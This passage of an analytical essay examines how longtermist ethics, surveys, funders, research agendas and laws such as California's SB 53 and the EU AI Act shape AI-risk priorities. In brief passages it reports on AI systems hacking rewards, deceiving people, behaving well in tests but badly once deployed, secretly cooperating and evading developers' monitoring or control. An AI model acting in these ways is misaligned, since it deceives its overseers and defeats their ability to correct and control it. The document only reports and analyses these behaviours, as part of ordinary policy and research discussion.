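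A more recent poll covered a disagreement that matters more for priorities. For *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML, a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers as well as readers of an effective altruist forum. One statement in the poll was that, at the margin, preventing AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale is more important than preventing existential catastrophe. On a scale from −5 to 5, forum readers leaned against it, averaging −1.2, and the researchers leaned towards it, averaging 1.2.

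The researchers were an unusual group. One commenter counted at least seven who work mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, and CaML accepted the criticism. The result still shows that people used to thinking about vast futures can disagree about whether extinction is the worst possible outcome.

Among more typical safety researchers, the main fear is that a misaligned system will seize control. Of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and 2024, seven accepted this scenario to some degree and two rejected it, while some put more weight on extreme inequality, instability or people gradually losing influence over their own institutions. But the interviews included only people who already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* makes a similar point about a survey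 at a summit on existential security, which people who worry mainly about present harms were unlikely to attend. Such samples can show what safety researchers fear, but not whether ethics led them to fear it, because people with the same ethics and different fears are missing.

### How other AI researchers rank the dangers

Researchers outside the movement take extinction seriously too, but more of them are strongly concerned about other risks. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that 86 per cent of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about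 misinformation such as deepfakes, 79 per cent about manipulation of public opinion, 73 per cent about authoritarian misuse and 71 per cent about economic inequality.

A 10 per cent chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. A researcher who believed that figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would probably put extinction far above deepfakes. The survey did not make respondents choose between the two, so many of them may rank the dangers this way. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports criticism that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

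In summer 2024, University College London asked 4,260 AI researchers about the technology's future. Ananya Karanam, a member of the team, argues in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers suggest most researchers are not worried about that threat. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the team collected the answers before models could reason at length, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now. Some of the disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many experts who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety, although people who already find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it.

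*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent ranking. Over three rounds, 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries judged 24 risks for the five years to 2030, and between rounds they saw each other's anonymous reasons. The five risks they rated most severe were almost level: dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. When the specialists each picked their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks led with only 27 per cent, followed by concentration of power with 24 per cent.

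Misalignment was in neither top five, though it overlaps with dangerous capabilities, which include deception and a system's ability to copy itself. But about three-quarters of the money in Coefficient Giving's four publicized grants of 2026 pays for research on misalignment. The specialists did not judge how neglected each risk was or how much a grant could reduce it, so a funder could accept all their ratings and still choose misalignment for reasons other than ethics.

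The scoring method also treats very large harms differently from an expected-value calculation. The specialists spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A harm that kills up to a million people is at level 4, and anything worse is at level 5, whether it kills two million people or everyone. Suppose one danger is certain to kill 500,000 people, and another has a 50 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion and a 50 per cent chance of doing almost nothing. The first scores 4 and the second scores 3, although the second kills 8,000 times as many people in expectation.

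With no new safeguards, the specialists gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, compared with 13 per cent for false information, but false information ranked higher for average severity. The scale does not record how much of the 17 per cent was the chance of extinction, which a longtermist would want to know.

Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Both effects would change the size of the probabilities more obviously than the ranking of the risks.

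### Is extinction uniquely bad?

Opinion polls can make it seem that the public already agrees with longtermists. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the two polls but cautions that they asked different populations at different times.

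People can agree with such a statement without giving up anything else. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63 per cent of 185 Americans thought reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven everyday issues, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

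Parfit had predicted that most people would judge extinction only a little worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this by asking people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter meant finding extinction uniquely bad.

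The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility, which made the immediate suffering less vivid. A third reminded people that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. The last described that future as very long and better than today in every way. The table shows the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

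| Version | 1,251 UK adults | 855 US adults | 196 Oxford students | 71 people who put existential risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50 | 39 | not asked | not asked |
| Very long and very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about the unprompted answer, but a sentence or two about the future was enough to double the share who agreed with him. Among the general public, every difference from the unprompted version was statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States. The percentages leave out people who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. If those people are counted as disagreeing with Parfit, the share who agreed with him in Britain still rises from 19 per cent with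 no extra information to 39 per cent with the reminder and 67 per cent with the very good future.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually think about the victims of extinction and neglect the long-term consequences. Their first study also suggests that expectations about the future matter more than population ethics. Among 183 Americans, those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse (r = 0.51). Thinking extinction bad was less strongly correlated (r = 0.22) with agreeing that a new happy person makes the world better, which is close to the total view. A person can therefore move towards the longtermist's judgement by becoming more hopeful, without adopting a new moral theory.

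The researchers recruited the people in the table's last column through an effective altruism newsletter and groups devoted to existential risk. Only 28 of them answered the unprompted question after giving the expected ranking. Schubert and colleagues suggest that finding extinction uniquely bad may be a key motive for working to prevent it. They may be right, but people in those groups could easily have encountered Parfit's thought experiment after joining, and the study does not show what they believed before. None of the three outcomes in the study mentions AI, so it can help explain why someone puts preventing extinction first, but not why they then choose to work on AI over pandemics.

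Coleman and colleagues then tested whether expected-value reasoning itself changes priorities. They spent 10 to 15 minutes training some of their 568 American participants to multiply a disaster's probability by its harm, and most of those trained solved the practice problems. All participants then rated their spending preferences on a scale from −3 (everyday issues such as healthcare) to 3 (extinction risks). The trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68.

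Training lowered people's median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 per cent to 5 per cent. Careful thought about probability could weaken the case for prioritizing extinction risk by making people less alarmed, even as multiplying probability by the size of the loss strengthens it. Neither effect changed the final ranking in this experiment.

In another experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The median answer was 20 per cent. It was 9.5 per cent among people who had first answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million, but their spending priorities did not change either.

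Even the median answer of 9.5 per cent is high for anyone who adds up lives. If 8 billion deaths are 8,000 times as bad as one million, someone who demands certainty before making the city the top priority should need a probability of only 0.0125 per cent for the whole world. The median answer was 760 times that. Most people evidently do not scale their concern with the number of lives, at least when they answer a survey.

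These results weaken the idea that exposure to the arithmetic is enough to make someone put extinction risk first. The arithmetic may still have influenced people like Karnofsky, who spent years on the arguments and had real money to allocate. The training also didn't involve counting future generations.

### Do extinction stories lower concern about present harms?

Critics of the extinction priority argue that it distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of that claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

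One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

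The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The next table shows the same headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms, relative to the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
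| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, chance alone would produce three or four apparent effects at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so significance here is corrected for the number of tests. The only result that supports the critics, a fall of 0.42 in perceived impact, narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

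In a message-testing study with similar findings, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for organizations that campaign on AI or advise campaigns, so they have a practical interest in finding what persuades people. If they are right, public demand probably doesn't explain how much money goes to extinction risk.

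The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not immediately make ordinary readers care less about bias or job losses. Years of coverage or a single briefing to a minister might have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of attention to present ones.

Participants also rated each danger separately, so they could give both kinds a 9 out of 10 without choosing between them. But a foundation that has set aside $10 million for AI can give more to one project only by giving less to others, and a doctoral student who spends four years studying deceptive models cannot spend them studying biased hiring software. This kind of distraction could happen even if no voter's opinion changed.

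## How the ranking entered research agendas

Doctoral students usually pick topics from problems that supervisors, conferences and funders already recognize. Several of the people who first listed such problems for AI safety moved in the same circles as the donors who put extinction first, but their lists also include many problems that people with quite different ethics would want to solve.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

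In a 2024 article for *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the AI safety field's ideas spread. They describe the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. A summary from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked together, lists the four places they looked: web forums and career advising, which bring people in; forecasts of when dangerous AI might arrive; research papers, which turn the danger into technical problems; and prize competitions, which pay outsiders to work on the community's questions. A descriptive study like this can show how ideas spread, but not how many people changed their minds.

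Many alignment researchers post their work on the forum LessWrong. *From Paperclips to Bombs* reports that 63.9 per cent of its members accept consequentialist ethics and 56.5 per cent work in computing. Consequentialist programmers seem likely to turn a moral concern about extinction into technical problems, but the figures can't show whether the ethics or the programming mattered more.

The FTX Future Fund prize for changing the fund's forecasts is an example of the fourth route. An entrant could win $500,000 by moving the fund's 15 per cent estimate of the risk from misaligned AI down to 7 per cent or up to 35. The fund asked entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on LessWrong or one of two related forums, though they could also publish elsewhere.

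People could also take part without accepting the ethics behind the ranking. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that some computer science professors used Future Fund money to take a semester off teaching and thought of it as an ordinary grant. Others told Ahmed they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. A moral ranking can therefore influence what people work on even if they have never thought about it, which is one reason surveys of researchers' beliefs may understate its effect.

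The study has no comparison group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) point out in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that nobody has studied the AI ethics community in the same way. It too has favourite conferences and shared convictions, so we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed. The contributors to the special issue also reviewed one another's papers. The editors chose this arrangement because earlier reviewers elsewhere had discouraged criticism of the research community, but the study may have faced few sceptical readers as a result.

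### Problems worth solving on any ethics

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the three friends whose views had influenced Karnofsky's forecast, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with three colleagues in 2016. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, credits that paper with setting the field's early technical agenda. The three friends therefore helped persuade the largest funder that AI was urgent and also helped decide what work on it would involve.

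"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covers "unintended and harmful behavior" that results from poor design. It selects harms by their cause and sets no minimum size. It leaves out harms from systems that work as their owners intend, however many people those harms affect. One example is an accurate face-recognition system that police use to track protesters.

The table gives an everyday and a catastrophic version of each of the five problems. Roytburg and Miller connect the first three to catastrophe. The everyday examples and the last two catastrophic ones are illustrations.

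| Problem | Everyday version | Catastrophic version |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects: damage that the instructions never mentioned | A delivery robot knocks over pedestrians | An AI uses up the world's resources to make paperclips |
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task | A call-centre program hangs up on difficult customers | An AI deceives people in order to reach its goal |
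| Scalable oversight: more decisions than people can check | A benefits office cannot review every automated refusal | People must supervise a system much cleverer than they are |
| Safe exploration: harm done while learning | A trading program loses a client's savings | A powerful system tries something that nobody can undo |
| Distributional shift: conditions unlike those in training | A scan reader fails at a new hospital | A system behaves well in tests and badly once it has real power |

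A contractualist has good reason to want the everyday versions of the five problems solved, since each injured pedestrian or wrongly refused claimant has a strong complaint. Work on any of the five can be justified without adding up effects on future generations. The size of the stakes matters more when researchers decide what counts as a solution. A hospital can stop once its scan reader works on its own patients, but someone worried about extinction wants a method that will still work on systems far more capable than any that exist.

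The agenda's practical tone doesn't prove that its motives were modest, because even researchers who fear long-term risks can only experiment on systems that already exist. *What just happened?*, an essay on the history of alignment research, treats the agenda as an early step in a turn towards practical experiments, at about the time Open Philanthropy entered the field.

### An agenda that starts from extinction

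In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) still knew of no technical agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. They thought researchers tended to explain relevant work through its smaller applications because these were more concrete. They tried to fill the gap with 29 research directions, each chosen for its potential to help humanity survive.

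"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" concentrates on extinction rather than smaller global catastrophes, on the grounds that extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it matters. The paper explicitly does not argue for survival as an overriding ethical priority, and it does not rank its 29 research directions. It quotes a 2007 article by Jason Matheny which warns that people may wrongly discount future lives, so longtermist ideas were part of the background. But a reader who cares only about people alive today could use the whole agenda.

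Many of the directions would appeal to almost anyone, including making AI decisions easier to explain, getting systems to report how confident they are, and shutting them down safely. Critch and Krueger expected people to pursue many of them for reasons unrelated to extinction. Other directions concern how large numbers of AI systems, serving many different owners, could settle into arrangements that people find acceptable. In 2020, that work was harder to justify by pointing to people such systems had already harmed.

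Choosing extinction as the criterion also changed the reasons for including familiar problems. Critch and Krueger list the economic displacement of workers among the social conditions that could lead to catastrophe. Karnofsky had tentatively ranked unemployment low as a harm in itself, but in their agenda it matters as a step towards extinction. Critch and Krueger treat fairness and accountability similarly, as problems that could become matters of survival if AI gains enough influence over the world. Under this criterion, a project on biased lending qualifies if it helps us learn how to govern powerful AI, but the harm to a family refused a mortgage doesn't count towards including it.

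### When one failure is too many

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrow from the engineers who keep chemical plants and aircraft safe. They break risk down as follows:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability ÷ ability to cope

A chemical company can use safer chemicals, build far from towns or give its workers protective clothing. These measures lower the formula's first three terms, respectively. If people could never recover from losing control of AI, their ability to cope would be zero, and Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the risk would be "limitlessly great". They offer the formula as a guide to thinking, not exact arithmetic. Taken literally, it would give every possible cause of extinction the same infinite score, so it could rank AI above car crashes but could not rank it against asteroids.

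They also measure safety in "nines of reliability". If p is the chance that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99 per cent reliability has two nines and 99.9 per cent has three. Most products reach a point where they are safe enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that existential risks have no such point, because humanity cannot afford even one failure. They add that each extra nine makes civilization last about ten times longer on average, so the benefits of more safety do not fall off steeply.

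The next table applies their argument to 8 billion people, with reliability measured over a century.

| Chance of avoiding extinction each century | Nines | Average survival | Expected deaths this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 1 | about 1,000 years | 800 million |
| 99 per cent | 2 | about 10,000 years | 80 million |
| 99.9 per cent | 3 | about 100,000 years | 8 million |

Going from one nine to two adds 9,000 years, and going from two to three adds 90,000. But in expectation the first step saves 720 million of the people alive now, while the second saves only 72 million. The formula looks like neutral engineering but includes longtermist premises. The benefits keep growing only if we count the people who would live in those extra years. On a person-affecting view they shrink quickly, as they do for ordinary products. The argument also assumes that the improvement lasts through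 every later century, an assumption Thorstad criticized in Bostrom's calculation.

The research that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend is less distinctive than their argument for it. Two of their four areas, robustness and monitoring, are things a bank also needs. Robustness helps systems withstand unusual or hostile conditions, and monitoring helps people notice when something is wrong. The other two areas are alignment and the wider social causes of accidents, such as weak safety culture and competition. Their eight speculative hazards include weapons and misinformation, which most people would want to prevent whatever their ethics. They also include value lock-in, in which one group's values become permanent, and this matters much more to someone who counts the generations who would have to live under those values.

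They also warn that some safety work can backfire by making AI more capable, so they want research that improves safety relative to capability. That standard would rule out some projects that a hospital would pay for. Their reason is a forecast that more capable AI will be dangerous, which someone could accept without adding up future lives.

### Who writes with whom

Safety and ethics researchers share many problems but appear to work together less than one might expect. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences and workshops on machine learning, language, and AI safety or ethics. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Only 609 of the 6,442 remaining papers matched both safety and ethics terms.

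Their method creates part of the apparent division between the two sides. They found that 83.1 per cent of ties were within one side, a measure called homophily, whereas pairing authors at random would give about half. But a shared paper links two people and also helps decide which side each is on. If four people write two safety papers together and nothing else, they produce six ties within safety and none outside it, whatever they think of fairness research.

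By the same logic, a person with only safety papers cannot have a co-author with only ethics papers. The ties between the two sides must come from people who have written both kinds of paper, and the published percentages are consistent only if the calculation assigned each of these people to one side. They made up 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller also report that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between safety and ethics research, but in their detailed results this figure refers to authors, not papers. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-authorship routes between the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers have very many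 co-authors.

The distances between researchers suggest something more complicated than two closed camps. The table shows the percentage of author pairs connected by a given number of co-authorship steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23.6 | 15.0 | 16.9 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 29.5 | 33.8 |

Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than to reach another ethics author. Safety researchers form a tighter group than ethics researchers. Connections between the two groups are still rarer than chance would produce, at 16.9 per cent at five steps compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are shuffled.

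These networks can show who collaborates, but they do not measure anyone's ethics. A researcher who rejects aggregation and studies adversarial attacks looks the same in them as a longtermist who studies those attacks. Only one of the eight groups of safety terms concerns catastrophe, and the list includes words as general as "testing" and "validation". The sample also leaves out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and forum posts, where safety researchers publish much of their work.

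### What counts as safety research

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the definition of AI safety that researchers would state with the one they use in practice. Many would agree that the field tries to prevent or reduce harms from AI. That definition includes work on privacy, bias and the private concentration of power, yet people often treat these subjects as marginal. The difference matters because a field's boundaries influence what its members read and whom politicians consult as experts.

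*What Is AI Safety?* proposes taking the broad definition seriously and judging every project on its merits. Consequentialists should find this easy to accept. Someone who adds up harms may rank a bias project below one on misalignment and still count both as safety work, just as a doctor who thinks cancer is more urgent than arthritis still regards arthritis as a disease. Aggregation can explain why bias ranks low among safety problems, but not why it is often left off the list altogether.

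Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study. They took 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Since AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they added 1,397 papers from labs and individual researchers to the 383 they had collected for an earlier review. One of them read the titles and abstracts of all 3,550 papers and assigned each to up to three kinds of risk.

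Their safety sources include several groups with strong longtermist ties, such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Even so, the most common kind of risk in the safety papers was faulty specification, which includes poor modelling choices, unreliable benchmarks and systems that learn the quirks of one dataset. The most common remedy was to make systems more robust, as in the earlier review. Most people could see the value of this work without a theory about future generations.

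Abstracts are a poor guide to researchers' motives, though. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the wish to reduce existential risk motivates much safety research, and Critch and Krueger's remark about smaller applications would explain why readers may not notice this motive. But a few experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought their colleagues already spent too much time on theories of how their research would reduce risk. Some safety researchers evidently choose their problems without thinking much about what the research will lead to.

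Only safety researchers paid much attention to AI that improves itself or to AI agents that secretly cooperate. Ethics researchers did almost all the work on algorithmic management of employees, unequal environmental damage and people's inability to challenge automated decisions. They also often involve the people a system affects in their research, which safety researchers almost never do. This omission fits a habit of estimating harm from a distance, but training may explain it equally well, because computer scientists rarely learn how to run such studies.

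Over time, the safety abstracts have become more like the ethics abstracts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the two fields may be converging, though they warn that AI writing tools may instead be making all scientific prose sound alike.

### Huge stakes without a technical agenda

If the future could hold Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds, someone who adds up well-being should care enormously about whether those minds suffer. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, gives preventing large-scale suffering as one reason to study whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

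But the literature grew mainly from other ideas. Harris identifies eleven sources for it, and effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism together make up only one. The others include animal ethics, environmental ethics, law and research on how people interact with robots. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that the "civil rights of robots" might soon become a real problem, although his main aim was to clarify how we should talk about human minds. Of 270 publications that Harris searched, 101 mentioned science fiction and 71 mentioned Isaac Asimov, though he did not check each match by hand.

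Researchers in this area often seemed unaware of one another, and in 2022 Harris was still recommending that they create specialized journals, conferences and institutes. The enormous possible stakes had not been enough to produce an organized field. One likely reason is that there is no agreed test for whether a system feels anything, whereas AI safety researchers can measure whether a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. AI safety also had a large funder years earlier.

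### Training, venues and company needs

Practical pressures might have separated safety from ethics even if nobody had ranked extinction first. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes several of these pressures. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, but the article criticizes the network that Coefficient Giving supports.

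The need for computing power is the most obvious pressure on research agendas. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university department could afford. Researchers who wanted to study the newest systems therefore went to companies or to non-profits with good access to them. Ethics researchers can do much of their work without that access, for example by interviewing workers or auditing a product from outside.

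Publication habits also kept the groups apart. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay that Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research likens to three years elsewhere. Safety researchers turned to preprints and forums, where ethics researchers were less likely to see their work. Their hurry came partly from forecasts, since a researcher who expects human-level AI within two years has much more reason to skip peer review than one who expects it in fifty.

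Universities helped create the separation too. David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 agenda, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". US government funders had little interest in it either. Researchers whom academics did not take seriously had to find donors and colleagues elsewhere, and most of the willing donors had ties to effective altruism. The field's isolation was therefore partly a response to rejection, but it later became a habit. When Krueger asked safety researchers why they did not publish in ordinary venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

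Companies can influence what researchers study without forbidding any topic. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Fashion also influences which topics researchers choose. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has attracted a surge of work. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2022 agenda, blames this surge on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. He considers it misguided but shares their concern about catastrophe, so the dispute is about methods.

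These commercial pressures explain much of what safety researchers do. Companies need systems that follow instructions and resist attack, which fits the large share of papers on robustness. Commercial pressure explains less well why safety researchers neglected bias, since a biased product can also bring lawsuits and bad publicity. A better explanation is that fairness researchers have had two major conferences of their own since 2018 and had little reason to call their work safety.

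When Yudkowsky began writing about AI that improves itself, neither companies nor universities were asking for research on it. Academics showed little interest in the subject for years, and most of the people who kept working on it already thought extinction was the outcome to prevent and also thought AI might cause it.

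## How laws and company policies define the risks that count

Governments and companies have to decide which AI harms their rules will cover. Three US states have passed laws about harms above a certain size, while the European Union's AI Act mostly lists uses of AI that threaten people's rights, regardless of how many people they affect. Some supporters of laws with casualty thresholds do add up harms across victims, and a threshold suggests that kind of reasoning, but the details of the laws fit that explanation less well.

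### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also summarize their risk assessments whenever they release a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computer operations. The table compares the statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

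| Text | Term | People killed or seriously injured | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | "more than 50 people" | "more than one billion dollars" of property |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophic risk | "more than fifty people" | "more than one billion dollars" of property |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | "more than 50 people" | "more than $1,000,000,000" of property |
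| OpenAI | Severe harm | "thousands of people" | "hundreds of billions of dollars" |
| Anthropic | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number |

Anyone who puts deaths and dollars in one definition needs some idea of how they compare. If 50 victims are as serious as a $1 billion loss, each victim is equivalent to a $20 million loss. But all three states count a serious injury the same as a death, which someone carefully adding up harms would not do.

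The states also require the harm to come from "a single incident" in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Someone who simply added up harms would not write a law this way. Forty separate incidents that each killed 50 people would kill 2,000 in total, but none would reach the threshold, while a single incident that killed 51 could.

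Some duties don't depend on the total harm. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring if this materially raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. California allows 15 days for most reports, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

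### What the companies count

OpenAI's threshold is at least 40 times higher than the states' for casualties and 200 times higher for money. The company says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", which is close to the funders' criterion of importance. It tracks a danger most closely only if the danger also passes four other tests: it could plausibly happen, the relevant capability can be measured, the harm would be impossible with older tools, and the harm would be either immediate or irreparable.

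Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This definition is much closer to Bostrom's idea of existential risk than to California's threshold of 50 people. The company says it deliberately avoided statutory definitions in this policy and handles legal requirements in separate documents. But when Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for other developers that June, it recommended California's definition.

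Anthropic has also changed how it reasons about its own promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. This reasoning is consequentialist because it judges a commitment by its effect on total risk. Someone who believes that a company must not endanger people, whatever its rivals do, would find the argument less persuasive. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in selling models, so it doesn't show whether ethics or that interest mattered more.

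### Rights in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that amendments in July 2026 added further bans. None of these bans requires a minimum number of victims.

The Act permits other uses but classifies them as high-risk. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them. Providers must manage the risks and check the quality of their data, and organizations that use the systems must have people oversee them. The European Commission considers how many people a use could harm, among other factors, when it adds to the list, but the duties for a listed use don't depend on that number.

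Some organizations must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Article 27, reprinted in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, applies this duty to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of AI in credit and insurance. Their assessments must describe who may be affected, what could go wrong and how people can complain.

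The same Act has a separate tier for "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. The definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on health and safety, and it has no casualty threshold.

This tier has affected which risks companies list in their frameworks. In 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company would handle persuasion outside its main safety framework. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the EU's requirements, lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

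### One hundred thousand wrong rejections

Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 100,000 people who apply for jobs or benefits. Nobody dies, but each person loses $12,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. The table shows what each rule would require because of these rejections.

| Rule | Does it cover the case? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | None |
| OpenAI's severe-harm standard | No | None |
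| Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy | No | None |
| EU high-risk rules, public benefits agency | Yes | Assess effects on rights before use, provide human oversight, inform applicants and explain decisions on request |
| EU high-risk rules, ordinary private employer | Yes | The same, except for the rights assessment |
| EU systemic-risk rules | Only if the harm stems from the capabilities of a very powerful general-purpose model | The model's developer must assess and reduce the risk |

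The total exceeds the states' $1 billion threshold, but their laws would still not apply, because the system did none of the things the laws list and lost wages probably do not count as property damage. The case also fails OpenAI's tests, because the loss is far too small, employers could wrongly reject applicants long before frontier AI existed, and they can reconsider the applications.

Under the EU's high-risk rules, the duties would be the same if the system had wrongly rejected one person. But they would not guarantee anyone a job or compensation, and the July 2026 amendments postponed them until December 2027, so they do not yet help applicants in Europe. The systemic-risk rules already apply, and they require the developer of a very powerful model to assess whether it could help someone build a weapon.

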